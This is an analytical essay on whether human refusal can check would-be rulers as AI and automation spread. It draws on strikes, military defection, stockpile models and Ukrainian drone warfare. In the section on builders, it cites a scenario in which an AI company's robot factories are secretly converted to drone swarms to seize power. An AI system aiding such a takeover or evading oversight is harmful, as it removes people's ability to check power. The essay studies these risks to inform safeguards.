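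In late September 1984, during the miners' strike, the pit deputies voted heavily to strike too. They were supervisors, and by law no mine could operate without them, so their strike would have closed the pits that were still working. The Coal Board settled with them in late October, just before their strike was due to begin, while the miners, a much larger group with less leverage, went on losing.

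In Venezuela the stoppage was nearly complete. Many of the state oil company's managers joined the strike, and production fell from roughly 3 million barrels a day to a small fraction of that. Chávez sent troops to take over tankers, imported petrol and brought back retired staff. The government accused the contractor that ran the company's computers of locking the company out of its own systems. The economy shrank by more than a quarter in early 2003 compared with a year earlier, but Chávez remained president.

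Chávez survived the oil strike because the army and a loyal part of the workforce kept him supplied, even as ordinary Venezuelans queued for fuel and lost their jobs. A failed refusal can also leave a ruler with more reliable staff. A coup removed Chávez for two days in April 2002, and after loyal officers brought him back, he got rid of the officers who had joined it. The strike then let him do the same at the state oil company by showing which employees would not work for him.

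Of the refusals that failed, Myanmar's is closest to the situation that worries writers on AI. After the generals seized power on 1 February 2021, doctors stopped work, then railway staff, bank employees, teachers and many other officials. Trains stopped and most bank branches closed for weeks. But the army had its own hospitals, housing and businesses, and gas exports still brought in foreign currency. Soldiers drove railway workers' families out of state housing, arrested doctors and shot protesters. Some thousands of soldiers and police left, mostly one at a time, and no large unit changed sides. The generals had also detained the elected leaders on the first morning, so officials could not keep taking orders from them.

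The armed resistance that followed took much of the countryside from the army, so the refusal weakened the generals, but it did not undo the coup. The generals could stay in power for years without hospitals and schools, even though a society needs both.

### What the data on defection can establish

Case histories cannot show how often refusal works. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) studied 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to change a regime, end an occupation or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on that result. By this definition, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of violent ones succeeded.

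Defection can mean anything from disobeying an order to joining the other side, but Stephan and Chenoweth counted it only when security forces failed to carry out orders on a large scale. Defection made success 46 times more likely in the 94 nonviolent campaigns they analyzed, but had no statistically reliable effect in the 173 violent ones.

The figure of 46 is less dramatic than it sounds because it compares odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and odds become very large when failure is rare. It is also imprecise because the model estimates about twenty quantities from 94 campaigns. In their 2011 book, also titled *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth found that defections raise the probability of success by 60 per cent, according to a review in E-International Relations.

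The more serious problem is the order of events. Soldiers may change sides because the government is already losing. Suppose that of 100 campaigns, 50 will win and 50 will lose whatever the soldiers do, and that soldiers can see which way things are going. They defect in 25 of the winning campaigns and in only one of the losing ones. Campaigns with defections then have odds of success of 25 to 1, and campaigns without them have odds of 25 to 49, so

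(25 ÷ 1) ÷ (25 ÷ 49) = 49.

A figure close to Stephan and Chenoweth's can therefore appear even when defection has no effect. The example is invented, but it is close to their data, in which defections occurred in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns. They acknowledge that their design cannot establish causes, because it does not record the order of events.

Some defection probably follows success rather than causing it. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) reviews research finding that soldiers defect when they come to believe they are on the losing side. When the Soviet Union did not intervene in the East German uprising in 1989, for example, the security forces learned that nobody would rescue their government. In Berlin in 1920, the security police called for Kapp's resignation only once his coup was plainly failing.

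Defection still matters, because a soldier who leaves when he expects the government to fall also makes its fall more likely, and others who see him go revise their own expectations. The true effect of defection is probably well above zero and well below what the figure of 46 suggests. But these expectations can also help a ruler. Anything that makes him look certain to win will also keep his soldiers loyal, and a few hundred drones might do that without replacing any soldiers.

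Earlier studies found that counterbalancing, or using rival forces to check one another, can breed resentment and raise the risk of defection. Dworschak distinguishes this from specialisation, where a country might have one force for war and another for unrest at home. He argues that specialised forces expect to cope with an uprising and so have less reason to abandon the government. Peace Science Digest's summary of his results puts the likelihood of defection during a year of campaigning at 76 per cent in an average country with minimal specialisation and 14 per cent with moderate specialisation. These are predictions from a statistical model, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide. If the direction is right, a ruler who gave a dedicated internal force good automated equipment could reduce defections while that force was still staffed entirely by people.

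It is also uncertain whether peaceful protest causes defection. Stephan and Chenoweth expected that it would, since it is harder to shoot people who are not shooting back, but they found no significant difference in defection between nonviolent and violent campaigns. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence "limited and mixed" and think this is partly because researchers have lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. When they separate them, they find that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime and withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides are more likely in violent campaigns.

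Shirking is the easiest way for a frightened person to refuse, because it is deniable. A soldier can fire high or fail to find the house he was sent to. Partial automation probably undermines shirking more than other forms of refusal, since cameras and location data can show an officer which of his men went to the wrong street. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset on these behaviours, but it ends before cheap drones and automated face recognition were common.

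### Organised labour

Workers who control a bottleneck still need a way to act together, and trade unions are the obvious candidate. *Striking it Free* (2017), a study of unions in civil resistance campaigns, argues that unions give a campaign leverage because their members work in networks on which the state partly depends, and that their local branches and national structure make them hard to crush. The study finds that when national trade unions take part, a campaign is more likely to succeed in the short term and less likely to fail, and democracy is more likely to follow. A campaign's size is linked to its success but not to how well it avoids failure, which supports the view that who refuses matters as well as how many. The objection about the order of events applies here too, since union leaders may be more willing to join a movement that already looks likely to win.

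Refusal has a much poorer record against elected leaders who dismantle democracy step by step. In *Labor Unions Are Not the “Bulwark of Democracy”*, Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026) examined eleven episodes of democratic backsliding since 2000, including those in Hungary, Poland, Turkey, India and the United States. They relied on country experts, typically about ten for each country and year, to judge which groups actively opposed the government and which kept it in power. There was no episode in which a majority of the experts named unions as important opponents. In Poland and Mexico, a majority named them as supporters of the government. These judgements are crude, and Ahlquist and Ntounias note that the experts' answers shift when the party in office changes, but the pattern is consistent with the more detailed case studies they cite.

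They explain it mainly by what unions now have to lose. Membership has fallen across rich democracies. In the American private sector, it has fallen from about 35 per cent of workers in the mid-twentieth century to under 6 per cent. Many unions depend instead on legal privileges, such as automatic dues collection, which a hostile government can cancel. Public-sector unions are the most exposed, since the state is also their members' employer. Accommodation can therefore be the rational choice for a weak union.

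Germany's main union federation was central to the strike against Kapp in 1920. In 1933, as Ahlquist and Ntounias recount, it declared itself neutral towards the Nazis and joined their May Day parades, and stormtroopers occupied its offices the next day. By then some six million Germans were out of work, so strikers would have been easy to replace. Hitler had also been lawfully appointed, so officials had no rival government to obey. Partial automation could again make strikers easy to replace if it put large numbers of people out of work while a smaller number stayed essential.

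Ahlquist and Ntounias suggest that unions may respond better to a sudden, visible attack on democracy than to gradual erosion. Their example is South Korea, where a large union confederation began to organise a general strike within hours of President Yoon Suk Yeol declaring martial law in December 2024. This is weaker evidence about strikes than it looks, because parliament voted against the decree in under three hours and Yoon lifted it after about six, too soon for any loss of production to hurt him. Soldiers who moved slowly at the parliament building probably mattered more. But the distinction between sudden and gradual attacks seems sound, and the people a ruler needs may therefore protect better against a coup than against backsliding.

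### Why some refusals succeed, and which ones history records

The behaviour of the armed forces explains the results in the eight cases much better than the number of people who refused. Refusal by a few hundred soldiers succeeded in Moscow, while refusal by several hundred thousand public employees failed in Myanmar. In each success, the people with weapons either would not or could not break the refusal, and in each failure the government could count on its police or troops. In Berlin, part of the army supported Kapp but could not get the city running. Speed also mattered. Three of the four successes took two weeks or less, which left the ruler no time to train replacements or import supplies. Stephan and Chenoweth likewise find that longer nonviolent campaigns are less likely to succeed fully, although this is partly because campaigns end once they win.

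If the armed forces matter this much, civilian workers' leverage depends on soldiers' reluctance to coerce them. A ruler who automated coercion first could weaken power-station engineers and oil workers without automating any of their jobs, because he could then force them back to work, as the Shah briefly did. Eight cases are too few to establish this, but the possibility is a reason to assess the groups' bargaining power together.

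People whom a ruler hardly needs also depend on people the ruler needs more. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, and the occupation and fighting killed close to a third of the population. In 1991, Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people at a funeral procession, and a film of the massacre reached the outside world. Stephan and Chenoweth describe how activists then changed their approach. They learned Indonesian, worked with opposition groups in Indonesia and lobbied the foreign governments that armed it. The territory voted for independence in 1999, after Indonesia's dictator had fallen. The Timorese had little to withhold from the occupiers, but they could reach people whose cooperation the occupiers needed. This approach would not work if machines replaced those people.

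These events are all well known, which makes them a biased sample, because strikes that fail almost immediately are seldom remembered. Stephan and Chenoweth worried about the same bias in their data, since campaigns that the authorities crush early leave little trace, and they circulated their list among experts to find missing failures. The 53 per cent success rate is therefore probably too high for people who are only beginning to consider refusing.

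The data have another problem besides missing records. *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* argues that major nonviolent campaigns are less likely in dictatorships where the security forces are tied to the ruler personally, and that such forces are more likely to repress the protests that occur. If so, the campaigns in the data come disproportionately from countries where soldiers were already less dependable, and they are weak evidence about a ruler whose guards are loyal to him. Partial automation could put more rulers in that position.

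Some of the bias runs the other way, because studies of coups miss the ones that were never attempted. A general may abandon a plan because he expects too many of the officers, clerks and engineers he needs to refuse. Dependence on people may have had most of its effect through plans abandoned this way. This effect would also be the hardest to notice losing if automation led generals to decide differently.

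## Help needed once and help needed continuously

In 1974, power-station workers helped bring down Northern Ireland's government by reducing the electricity supply. The people who had built the stations could not have done the same, because they had no work left to withhold. A ruler has a one-time dependence on the builders, which ends when the station is finished, and an ongoing dependence on the people who run and repair it, which lasts as long as he wants electricity.

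The same division applies to an automated power base, meaning the weapons, computers, factories and energy supply that would let a ruler govern with little human help. He can dismiss the people who assembled his drones or poured the concrete for his data centre, but he needs some of the people who repair the drones or keep the data centre powered until machines can do that work. The table roughly sorts the main parts of such a power base. A fab is a factory that makes computer chips.

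| Part | Built once | Needs upkeep | Needs constant operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Training | Security fixes, retraining as conditions change | Little human work, but computers and power at every moment |
| Computer chips | Manufacture and installation | Replacement of failed chips | Very little |
| Data centre | Building, grid connection, cooling plant | Swapping failed machines, servicing pumps and generators | Unbroken power and cooling, a small staff |
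| Drones and robots | Design and assembly | Batteries, motors, damage | Charging, loading and, in some systems, human approval of each strike |
| Ammunition | Manufacture of a stock | Little, in good storage | Resupply, because use destroys it |
| Gas or coal power station | Construction | Overhauls of turbines and boilers | Control-room staff and fuel |
| Solar panels and batteries | Installation | Occasional new electronics | Very little |
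| Robot factory | Construction, first machine tools | Worn tools and spare parts | A steady flow of materials |
| Fab | Construction, installation of tools | Servicing by specialist engineers | Staff, gases and chemicals round the clock |

A ruler notices the loss of operators sooner than the loss of maintenance workers. A coal station without control-room staff may shut down the same day, while one without a maintenance crew could run for months. Whether a dependence counts as one-time also depends on how long the ruler needs the equipment. If drones last three years, someone who wants them for the day of a coup needs their makers once, but someone who intends to rule for twenty years needs about seven generations of drones, and therefore a drone industry.

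### How long a stock lasts without people

A simple model shows how much time a ruler could buy by building up a stock in advance. He starts with a stock K₀ of working equipment, which wears out at a constant rate d per year, and he loses control if it falls below a minimum, Kmin. If nobody repairs or replaces anything, the stock after t years is K₀ × e^(−dt), and it stays above the minimum for

T = ln(K₀/Kmin) / d years.

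If K₀ is 100, Kmin is 40 and d is 0.1, then T is 0.916 ÷ 0.1, or about 9 years. If d is 0.3 instead, T is about 3 years. All the numbers in this model are invented, and real equipment may wear out much faster or slower.

Each doubling of the stockpile adds ln 2 ÷ d years, which is about seven years at the lower rate of wear and a little over two at the higher. The added time is the same for every doubling, but each one requires twice as much new stock as the one before.

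Rivals can shorten T drastically. If they double their stock every year and only relative strength counts, the ruler's position shrinks at a rate of d + ln 2 per year. With d at 0.1, T is 0.916 ÷ 0.793, or about 14 months. Equipment that never wore out would extend this only to 16 months, and equipment that wore out three times as fast would shorten it to 11. Upkeep therefore hardly matters in such a race, but the ruler has to keep building, so the need for builders, which looked one-time, becomes continuous.

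Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, far faster than any large economy grows today. The 14-month figure therefore applies to a ruler facing foreign powers that have already automated almost everything and might use their strength against him. The longer figures apply if his only opponents are his own unarmed citizens.

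In the model, d is fixed, but it can rise once the skilled people leave, as it did for the Afghan air force in 2021. The United States had spent more than $8.5 billion on Afghanistan's air forces since 2010. Contractors still did most of the maintenance on most aircraft, according to *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), an audit by SIGAR, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. American defence officials told the auditors that the Afghans would always need some such help, as any modern air force does. Another inspector general predicted that without the contractors no type of aircraft would stay fit for combat "for more than a few months", according to Stars and Stripes' *Afghan air force won't be combat effective 'within months' if advisers leave*.

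The Afghan Air Force's contractors left in May and June 2021. The share of Black Hawk helicopters ready to fly fell from 77 per cent in April and May to 39 per cent in June, according to *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021). For the AC-208, a light attack plane, it fell from about 93 to 63 per cent. If the number of aircraft ready to fly halved every month, as it nearly did for the Black Hawks that June, it would fall from 100 to 40 in about six weeks.

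That rate reflects combat damage as well as wear, because the Taliban were advancing at the time. The shortage also got worse because, as some aircraft dropped out, crews flew the others harder and for longer between services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure*. Even if total flying only stays the same as a fleet shrinks, the fleet loses a constant number of aircraft each year instead of a constant fraction. A fleet of 100 that loses ten a year falls to 40 in six years, while the formula gives nine years.

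The magazine adds that the Afghans had enough trained pilots but too few skilled maintainers. Money and several years' warning had not solved the problem. A would-be ruler might do better with drones cheap enough to throw away when they break, but he would need a larger stock or a working factory.

### What builders know, and when

People who build something can refuse only before it is finished, and they have a political reason to refuse only if they know or suspect its purpose. Most people on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to make an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did know, and he left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one, but the work went on without him. Seventy scientists in Chicago signed a petition, dated 17 July 1945, asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender.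 The first successful test had taken place the day before, and by then the government no longer needed most of the signers.

The number of people on a project is a poor guide to how well it can keep its purpose secret. Suppose each person who understands the purpose has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. Exposure is almost certain with 1,000 such people, but the chance falls to 63 per cent with 100 and about 10 per cent with ten. If a project employs 1,000 people but only ten of them see more than their own component, the chance is still about 10 per cent.

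Davidson and colleagues treat the risk of being noticed as one of the main obstacles to building a private army. Building a significant military force today is "slow and visible", they write, because it takes many people a long time, and the state would notice and stop it well before the force could challenge a national army. They fear that AI could make the work both fast and secret. Systems from a single AI project might put more thought into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Once machines could also do the physical work, the factory would have no workers who could reveal what it was making. Building a private army is the only route they describe to a coup with military AI that doesn't require the state's own forces to have adopted such systems first.

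They name two kinds of people who might try it. A head of state or senior officer could abuse military procurement to assemble a personal guard. The head of an AI company with a near monopoly could build a huge industrial base and convert it to weapons production when challenged. In their illustration, a company raises trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make swarms of tiny drones, which neutralise leading officials and then patrol the capital.

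In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a smaller version. Someone in the executive might set up a group of automated factories inside a military research project and quickly produce advanced weapons. He is unsure whether this would work, because it depends heavily on what superintelligent AI could do with a modest amount of physical infrastructure.

Under partial automation the wholly secret version seems unlikely. It needs machines that can do nearly all the physical work, and by then many of the other dependencies would also have gone. Until then, construction crews, electricians and delivery drivers would know that the factory existed, though they might not know its purpose. Both of the plans that Davidson and colleagues describe could be hidden this way. The company's factories would be public and only the intention to convert them would be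 secret. The chief executive might not have formed that intention while people were building them. Davidson and colleagues consider it "riskier and less plausible" for a chief executive to build a secret army from the start.

They therefore recommend that governments oversee machinery according to what it *could* produce, whatever its declared purpose. This test seems right because it doesn't require a builder to guess anyone's motives. They also want government weapons research to involve enough people that a whistleblower would reliably notice an impending coup. But they point out that antitrust cases often take years, and overseers would still have to act in time.

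People whose help a ruler needs continuously don't have to foresee how he will use it. The technicians who maintain a president's police drones may have believed the drones were for catching burglars, but they can still stop work on the day he cancels the election. Ongoing help also matters after a ruler has seized power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that the soldiers returned the country to more democratic rule, because they could not run it well without other people's cooperation.

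But if the technicians wait until after the seizure to refuse, the president will command the police and can punish them more easily. He will also start training replacements as soon as he suspects them. Their leverage is therefore probably greatest in the first days after the seizure, when the purpose has become obvious and he has had little time to adapt.

### Stockpiles and the people who fill them

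Stockpiling turns an ongoing dependence into a one-time dependence. If a president orders two years of spare parts before he cancels the election, the people who made them cannot strike effectively until the parts run out, because they have already done the work they might have refused to do.

The coal that Thatcher's government stored before the miners' strike is an example of help given in advance. Britain generated more than 80 per cent of its electricity from coal, and a conventional reserve at the pits would have been useless in a strike because nobody could have moved it. In the summers of 1981 to 1983, the government paid to move surplus coal to the power stations early. David Metz, then a civil servant in the Department of Energy, describes the scheme in *How the Miners' Strike Was Lost* (History Today, 2004). The power stations held a record 34 million tonnes in October 1983. The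 miners had dug the coal that would be used against them, and for most of that time they had no strike in view. An overtime ban that winter and cold weather helped to reduce the stock to 23 million tonnes by March 1984, when the strike began.

Metz estimates that if every miner had stopped work, 23 million tonnes of coal, with more oil and nuclear generation, would have kept the electricity on for about six months. But he estimates that the government's position would have been strong for about three months, far less than the strike lasted, because rationing would have had to start well before the coal ran out and everyone could have watched the stocks shrink.

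The miners who went on working made up the difference. A few weeks into the strike, about 60 of 170 pits were still producing some coal. Weekly deliveries to the power stations rose from 300,000 tonnes in early April to 650,000 by September, and the stocks stopped falling during the summer. In November the energy secretary, Peter Walker, told Parliament that there would be no power cuts that winter "if present coal supplies continue" (Hansard, 1984), and that the stations were getting virtually no imported coal. The reserve gave the government time, but without continued deliveries it would not have been enough to beat the miners.

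The stock model can include these working miners. If loyal workers add r units a year and a fraction d of the stock wears out each year, the stock settles at r ÷ d. With d at 0.3, keeping a stock of 100 intact takes 30 new or repaired units a year, but keeping it at the minimum of 40 takes only 12. A ruler who retains two-fifths of the usual repair work can therefore hold out indefinitely if he can live with the minimum. Even six units a year would extend his three years to about four and a half. So a strike by half the technicians might cause a great deal of disruption without ever pushing the stock below what the ruler needs to stay in power.

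People who refuse also have to guess how large the reserve is, and a government can keep them guessing. Jones reports in *Elaborate subterfuge in power stations kept lights on during miners strike* that the head of the generating board promised Thatcher that supplies were safe until June 1985. She and her advisers agreed to say in public only that electricity could last "well into 1985". The exact date would have helped a striker decide whether his family could manage until supplies ran short.

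### Could reserves last until full automation?

This suggests an objection to relying on ongoing dependence at all. If AI and robots will soon be able to maintain, supply and operate everything, a ruler's reserves only have to last until then, after which he no longer needs the people who might have refused. In the model's terms, he succeeds if T is longer than the time left until full automation.

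The objection is strong partly because the ruler chooses when to act. He can fill his stores quietly, wait until the interval they must cover looks short, and then seize power. He can also let ordinary life deteriorate, as Chávez did during the oil strike, and ration electricity for everyone except the police and the data centres. If he has a nine-year reserve of drones and needs it to last only three, the drone makers have no leverage he needs to worry about.

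The ruler needs a reserve for every bottleneck task, and the one that runs out first sets the limit. If his drones would last nine years, his chips three years and a spare part for the cooling pumps five months, he needs outside help after five months. He has to identify all of these items in advance, without help from people who might question his reasons. Some kinds of help are also hard to store. A warehouse can hold pumps, but finding out why a pump keeps failing takes a skilled person or an AI system good enough to replace that person.

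Reserves also do nothing to bring full automation closer. Someone has to build the robots and factories during the interval, and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that this would at first take more workers. It expects a first stage in which AI directs human labour, and roughly estimates that physical output would rise about tenfold in that stage. More productive workers and a larger workforce would each roughly double output, and better-run organisations would triple it. Even once perfect humanoid robots exist, the article expects that producing millions of them would take years.

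A ruler who wanted to complete the transition himself would therefore have to keep a large workforce cooperating during the period his reserves were meant to cover. This is the best answer to the objection, but it has two weaknesses. If AI can tell an untrained person which cable to connect, electricians become easier to replace, so the ruler might need many workers without needing any particular ones. He could also wait for companies abroad to build the robots and then buy them, which would make him dependent on sellers instead of workers.

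Nobody knows how long the interval would be, and estimates of when machines could do all this work vary widely. Suppose a ruler thinks full automation is equally likely to arrive at any time from one to ten years from now. A three-year reserve would then have about a 22 per cent chance of lasting long enough, and a nine-year reserve an 89 per cent chance. People who attempt coups tend to take risks, so they might act with only the shorter reserve, and three years of rule could do great harm even if it ended in collapse.

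The essential workers face the same uncertainty. If they expect machines to replace them soon, they have good reason to refuse early, while refusal can still hurt the ruler. But that expectation may also persuade them that he has already won and that they would be sacrificing their jobs or their freedom for nothing. The ruler therefore has an incentive to exaggerate the size of his reserves and how close full automation is.

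## Soldiers, police and weapon operators

A ruler with warehouses full of drones and ammunition still needs people to use them. State violence consists of many separate jobs, and machines have taken over some much faster than others. The table gives a rough picture of late 2026.

| Task | What machines do | What people still do | Main reason people remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Film constantly, flag likely targets | Check doubtful matches | Technical |
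| Deciding to attack | Very little alone | Choose or approve the target | Technical and policy |
| Firing | Fly the last stretch and strike | Launch, load, often steer | Technical, but weakening |
| Holding ground | Watch and shoot from a fixed post | Clear buildings, stop infiltrators | Technical |
| Arresting | Identify and track people | Detain, search, transport | Technical |
| Guarding | Watch, lock doors, raise alarms | Feed, move and restrain prisoners | Technical |
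| Maintenance | Report some faults | Recharge, reload, repair, redesign | Technical |
| Supply | Carry cargo, sometimes unsteered for most of the route | Load, plan, take over near the end | Technical |

Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, where a shortage of soldiers has pushed the army to automate quickly. War is an imperfect guide to repression. Ukrainian crews face an enemy who jams their radio links and hunts for them, problems that a ruler facing unarmed crowds would mostly avoid. But the crews rarely have to arrest anyone, as police do.

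### Finding, deciding and firing

Drones cause about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties in Ukraine and supply 86 per cent of the targeting data that Ukrainian commanders receive, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army. People can't watch that much footage, so software looks through it first. The software makes mistakes that a person would not. Trees confuse it, and it can mistake glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators double-check its matches, according to CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*.

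People still make most of the decisions to attack. In the usual arrangement described by Breaking Defense (2025), a person selects the target and software then flies the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. This could reduce the number of drones needed for a strike from eight or nine to one or two. Ukrainian units have since adopted more than 70 systems that use AI or computer vision, but the operator still has the final say over the target and the strike, according to Focus' *Тотальна війна дронів* ("Total Drone War"). CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI performs single functions very well but does not typically carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target.

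Swarms of drones that coordinate with one another were still in testing in May 2026, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). The company Swarmer has used a limited version in combat, in which the drones spread themselves over an area and people then choose the targets. Its chief executive, Alex Fink, says nobody can yet trust the technology to judge whether a target matters. Flying many drones at once is easier than judging targets. In Chinese light shows, one computer can direct more than 10,000 drones because each follows a preplanned path and nobody is trying to shoot it down.

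### Holding ground and carrying supplies

In the summer of 2025, a Ukrainian unit took prisoners without sending any infantry, according to ČT24's *Ukrajinská armáda popsala robotické útoky na ruské okupanty*, a Czech report on robot assaults. Soldiers had earlier tried to capture the position and failed, with heavy losses. The unit then sent four ground robots, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosive. One blew up the bunker entrance, another stopped outside, and the Russians inside wrote on a piece of cardboard that they were surrendering. The unit says it has since carried out more than 100 robot operations, sometimes using five or six explosive robots at once in place of an assault group.

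These machines were controlled remotely by a pilot miles behind the front. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026) could not easily corroborate the unit's claim, reported in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, that this was the first capture of its kind. They also quote Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, who expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without infantry.

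The best evidence that robots can replace infantry is a single robot with a machine gun that, according to Ukrainian officers, held a front-line position for 45 days. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, describes this case but argues that robots still cannot replace infantry, because soldiers have to clear the buildings when small groups of Russians slip into a town. Such infiltration is common. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, found that drones had compensated for Ukraine's shortage of recruits but left its defences brittle, and that Russian soldiers got through in groups of two to five.

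A small number of soldiers can hold a long front line. Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that at most 12 fighters cover 5 to 10 kilometres of front in some sectors. They can do this partly because almost anyone who moves in front of them is an enemy. A city is much harder to hold, because most people moving through it are going to work and the government usually wants to let them.

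Ground robots have spread fastest in supply. Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), and the vast majority were simple supply runs. A few robots can now drive themselves for long stretches. One covered nearly 20 kilometres on a route that soldiers had first scanned with a laser, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). But robots account for at most 0.3 per cent of medical evacuations, which suggests they are still far from doing jobs that need hands.

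### How many people stand behind each machine

Remote-controlled weapons need more people than they appear to. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a pre-programmed path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Older, larger platforms can need up to 150 to 200 people each, including maintenance, piloting and targeting crews, according to a commentary published by RUSI.

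In 2025 Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka of Ukraine's Da Vinci Wolves battalion said that every ground robot still needed a crew, and that the army had reduced the risk to its people but not their number (Verkkouutiset, *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää*). By November 2026 the same battalion was flying cargo drones in groups. One operator marks an area on a map, the software plans every route, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. Deliveries doubled within a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), but the ministry has an interest in reporting good news and gives no figure for the crews on the ground. Another Ukrainian unit has put five bombers under one pilot to save manpower (Mukhina, 2026, *One pilot, five bombers*).

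Suppose a ruler wants 1,000 small drones in service and each needs one pilot and five other staff, or 6,000 people in all. If one pilot can fly five drones, the ruler needs only 200 pilots but still 5,000 others, so the total falls by just 13 per cent, to 5,200. The split between pilots and others is invented, and a better drone might also need less care. But the calculation shows why readers can learn little about the size of the force from a headline about one pilot flying five bombers. The ruler has far fewer pilots to keep loyal but needs the same number of other staff.

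### Arresting and guarding

Police have automated watching people much more than arresting them. The police department in Chula Vista, California, has sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. The drones often arrive before any officer, and by the department's count they have let it handle about a fifth of these calls without a patrol car. Officers still go when somebody has to be detained. In Dallas in 2016, officers used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five of their colleagues, which was easier than arresting him by robot would have been.

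China's Xinjiang region offers the clearest evidence of how mass surveillance affects police numbers. Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 describe a computer system that flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017. Officials then sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally detained 706. Software produced the list, but police and guards had to find, question, transport and guard the people on it. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted roughly 100,000 security posts advertised in the region in about a year, or around four for every 1,000 inhabitants. Surveillance appears to create work for police as well as save it, at least while a government is building the system.

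A government can also punish people without arresting them. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, which barred them from trains and public buildings. Many of them had wanted to protest because they could not withdraw their savings. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five of the officials responsible. The restrictions worked only because staff at stations and doorways were checking everybody's codes, which automatic gates could have done without them.

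Prison guarding can be partly automated. Cameras and remote-controlled doors can keep prisoners in, but people still bring food, treat the sick and break up fights. A shortage of guards doesn't necessarily lead prisons to release anyone. At Waupun prison in Wisconsin, where more than half the guard posts were vacant, managers kept prisoners locked in their cells for most of the day for months, starting in March 2023. A ruler who didn't care how prisoners lived could hold them with fewer guards than a prison service normally wants.

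### Ten soldiers in Ghana

People still do so many tasks that machines are a long way from fully controlling a country. But Davidson and colleagues argue from three cases that a coup may need much less than full control. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon, 60 carried out the 1967 coup in Dahomey, and only 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A partly automated army might therefore contain more than enough machines to carry out a coup.

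The three plots led to very different lengths of rule, which suggests that the number of soldiers on the first night is a poor guide to how long a new ruler will last. Davidson and colleagues date the Gabon coup to 1963 and count it as a success, but it took place in February 1964, and French troops put M'ba back in office within about two days. In Dahomey the army ruled for a few months, handed the presidency to a civilian the following summer, and overthrew him in 1969. Jerry Rawlings, who led the Ghanaian coup, stayed in power for nineteen years, until 2001, and was an elected president from 1993.

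A small force can succeed in a coup because most other soldiers do nothing. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues this in *Seizing Power* (2014), using a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviews with Ghanaian officers. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Soldiers don't want to fight their own army, and they particularly don't want to be on the losing side. Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political views had little to do with which side they took.

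A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer prefers the elected government, and this preference is worth 2 points to him, while ending up on the losing side costs him 10. He thinks the coup will win with probability *p*. If he backs it, he loses 10(1 − *p*) on average, and if he backs the government he loses 10*p* − 2. He joins the coup when

10(1 − *p*) < 10*p* − 2, that is, when *p* > 0.6.

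A soldier will help plotters he dislikes once he thinks they are somewhat more likely than not to win. So plotters try to raise his estimate of their chances. They seize the radio station and announce that the army has already joined them, a tactic Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. In his interview with AXRP, Davidson describes another method from Singh's book, in which the plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

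Orbach (2017), a historian of coups, accepts much of this in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* but thinks Singh dismisses ideology too quickly. He points out that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. In February 1936 more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied central Tokyo, and some senior generals seemed ready to support them until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. In Germany in July 1944, officers who had begun to follow the plotters deserted them once the radio announced that Hitler was alive. In both cases, soldiers would not act against one particular man, however strong the plotters looked.

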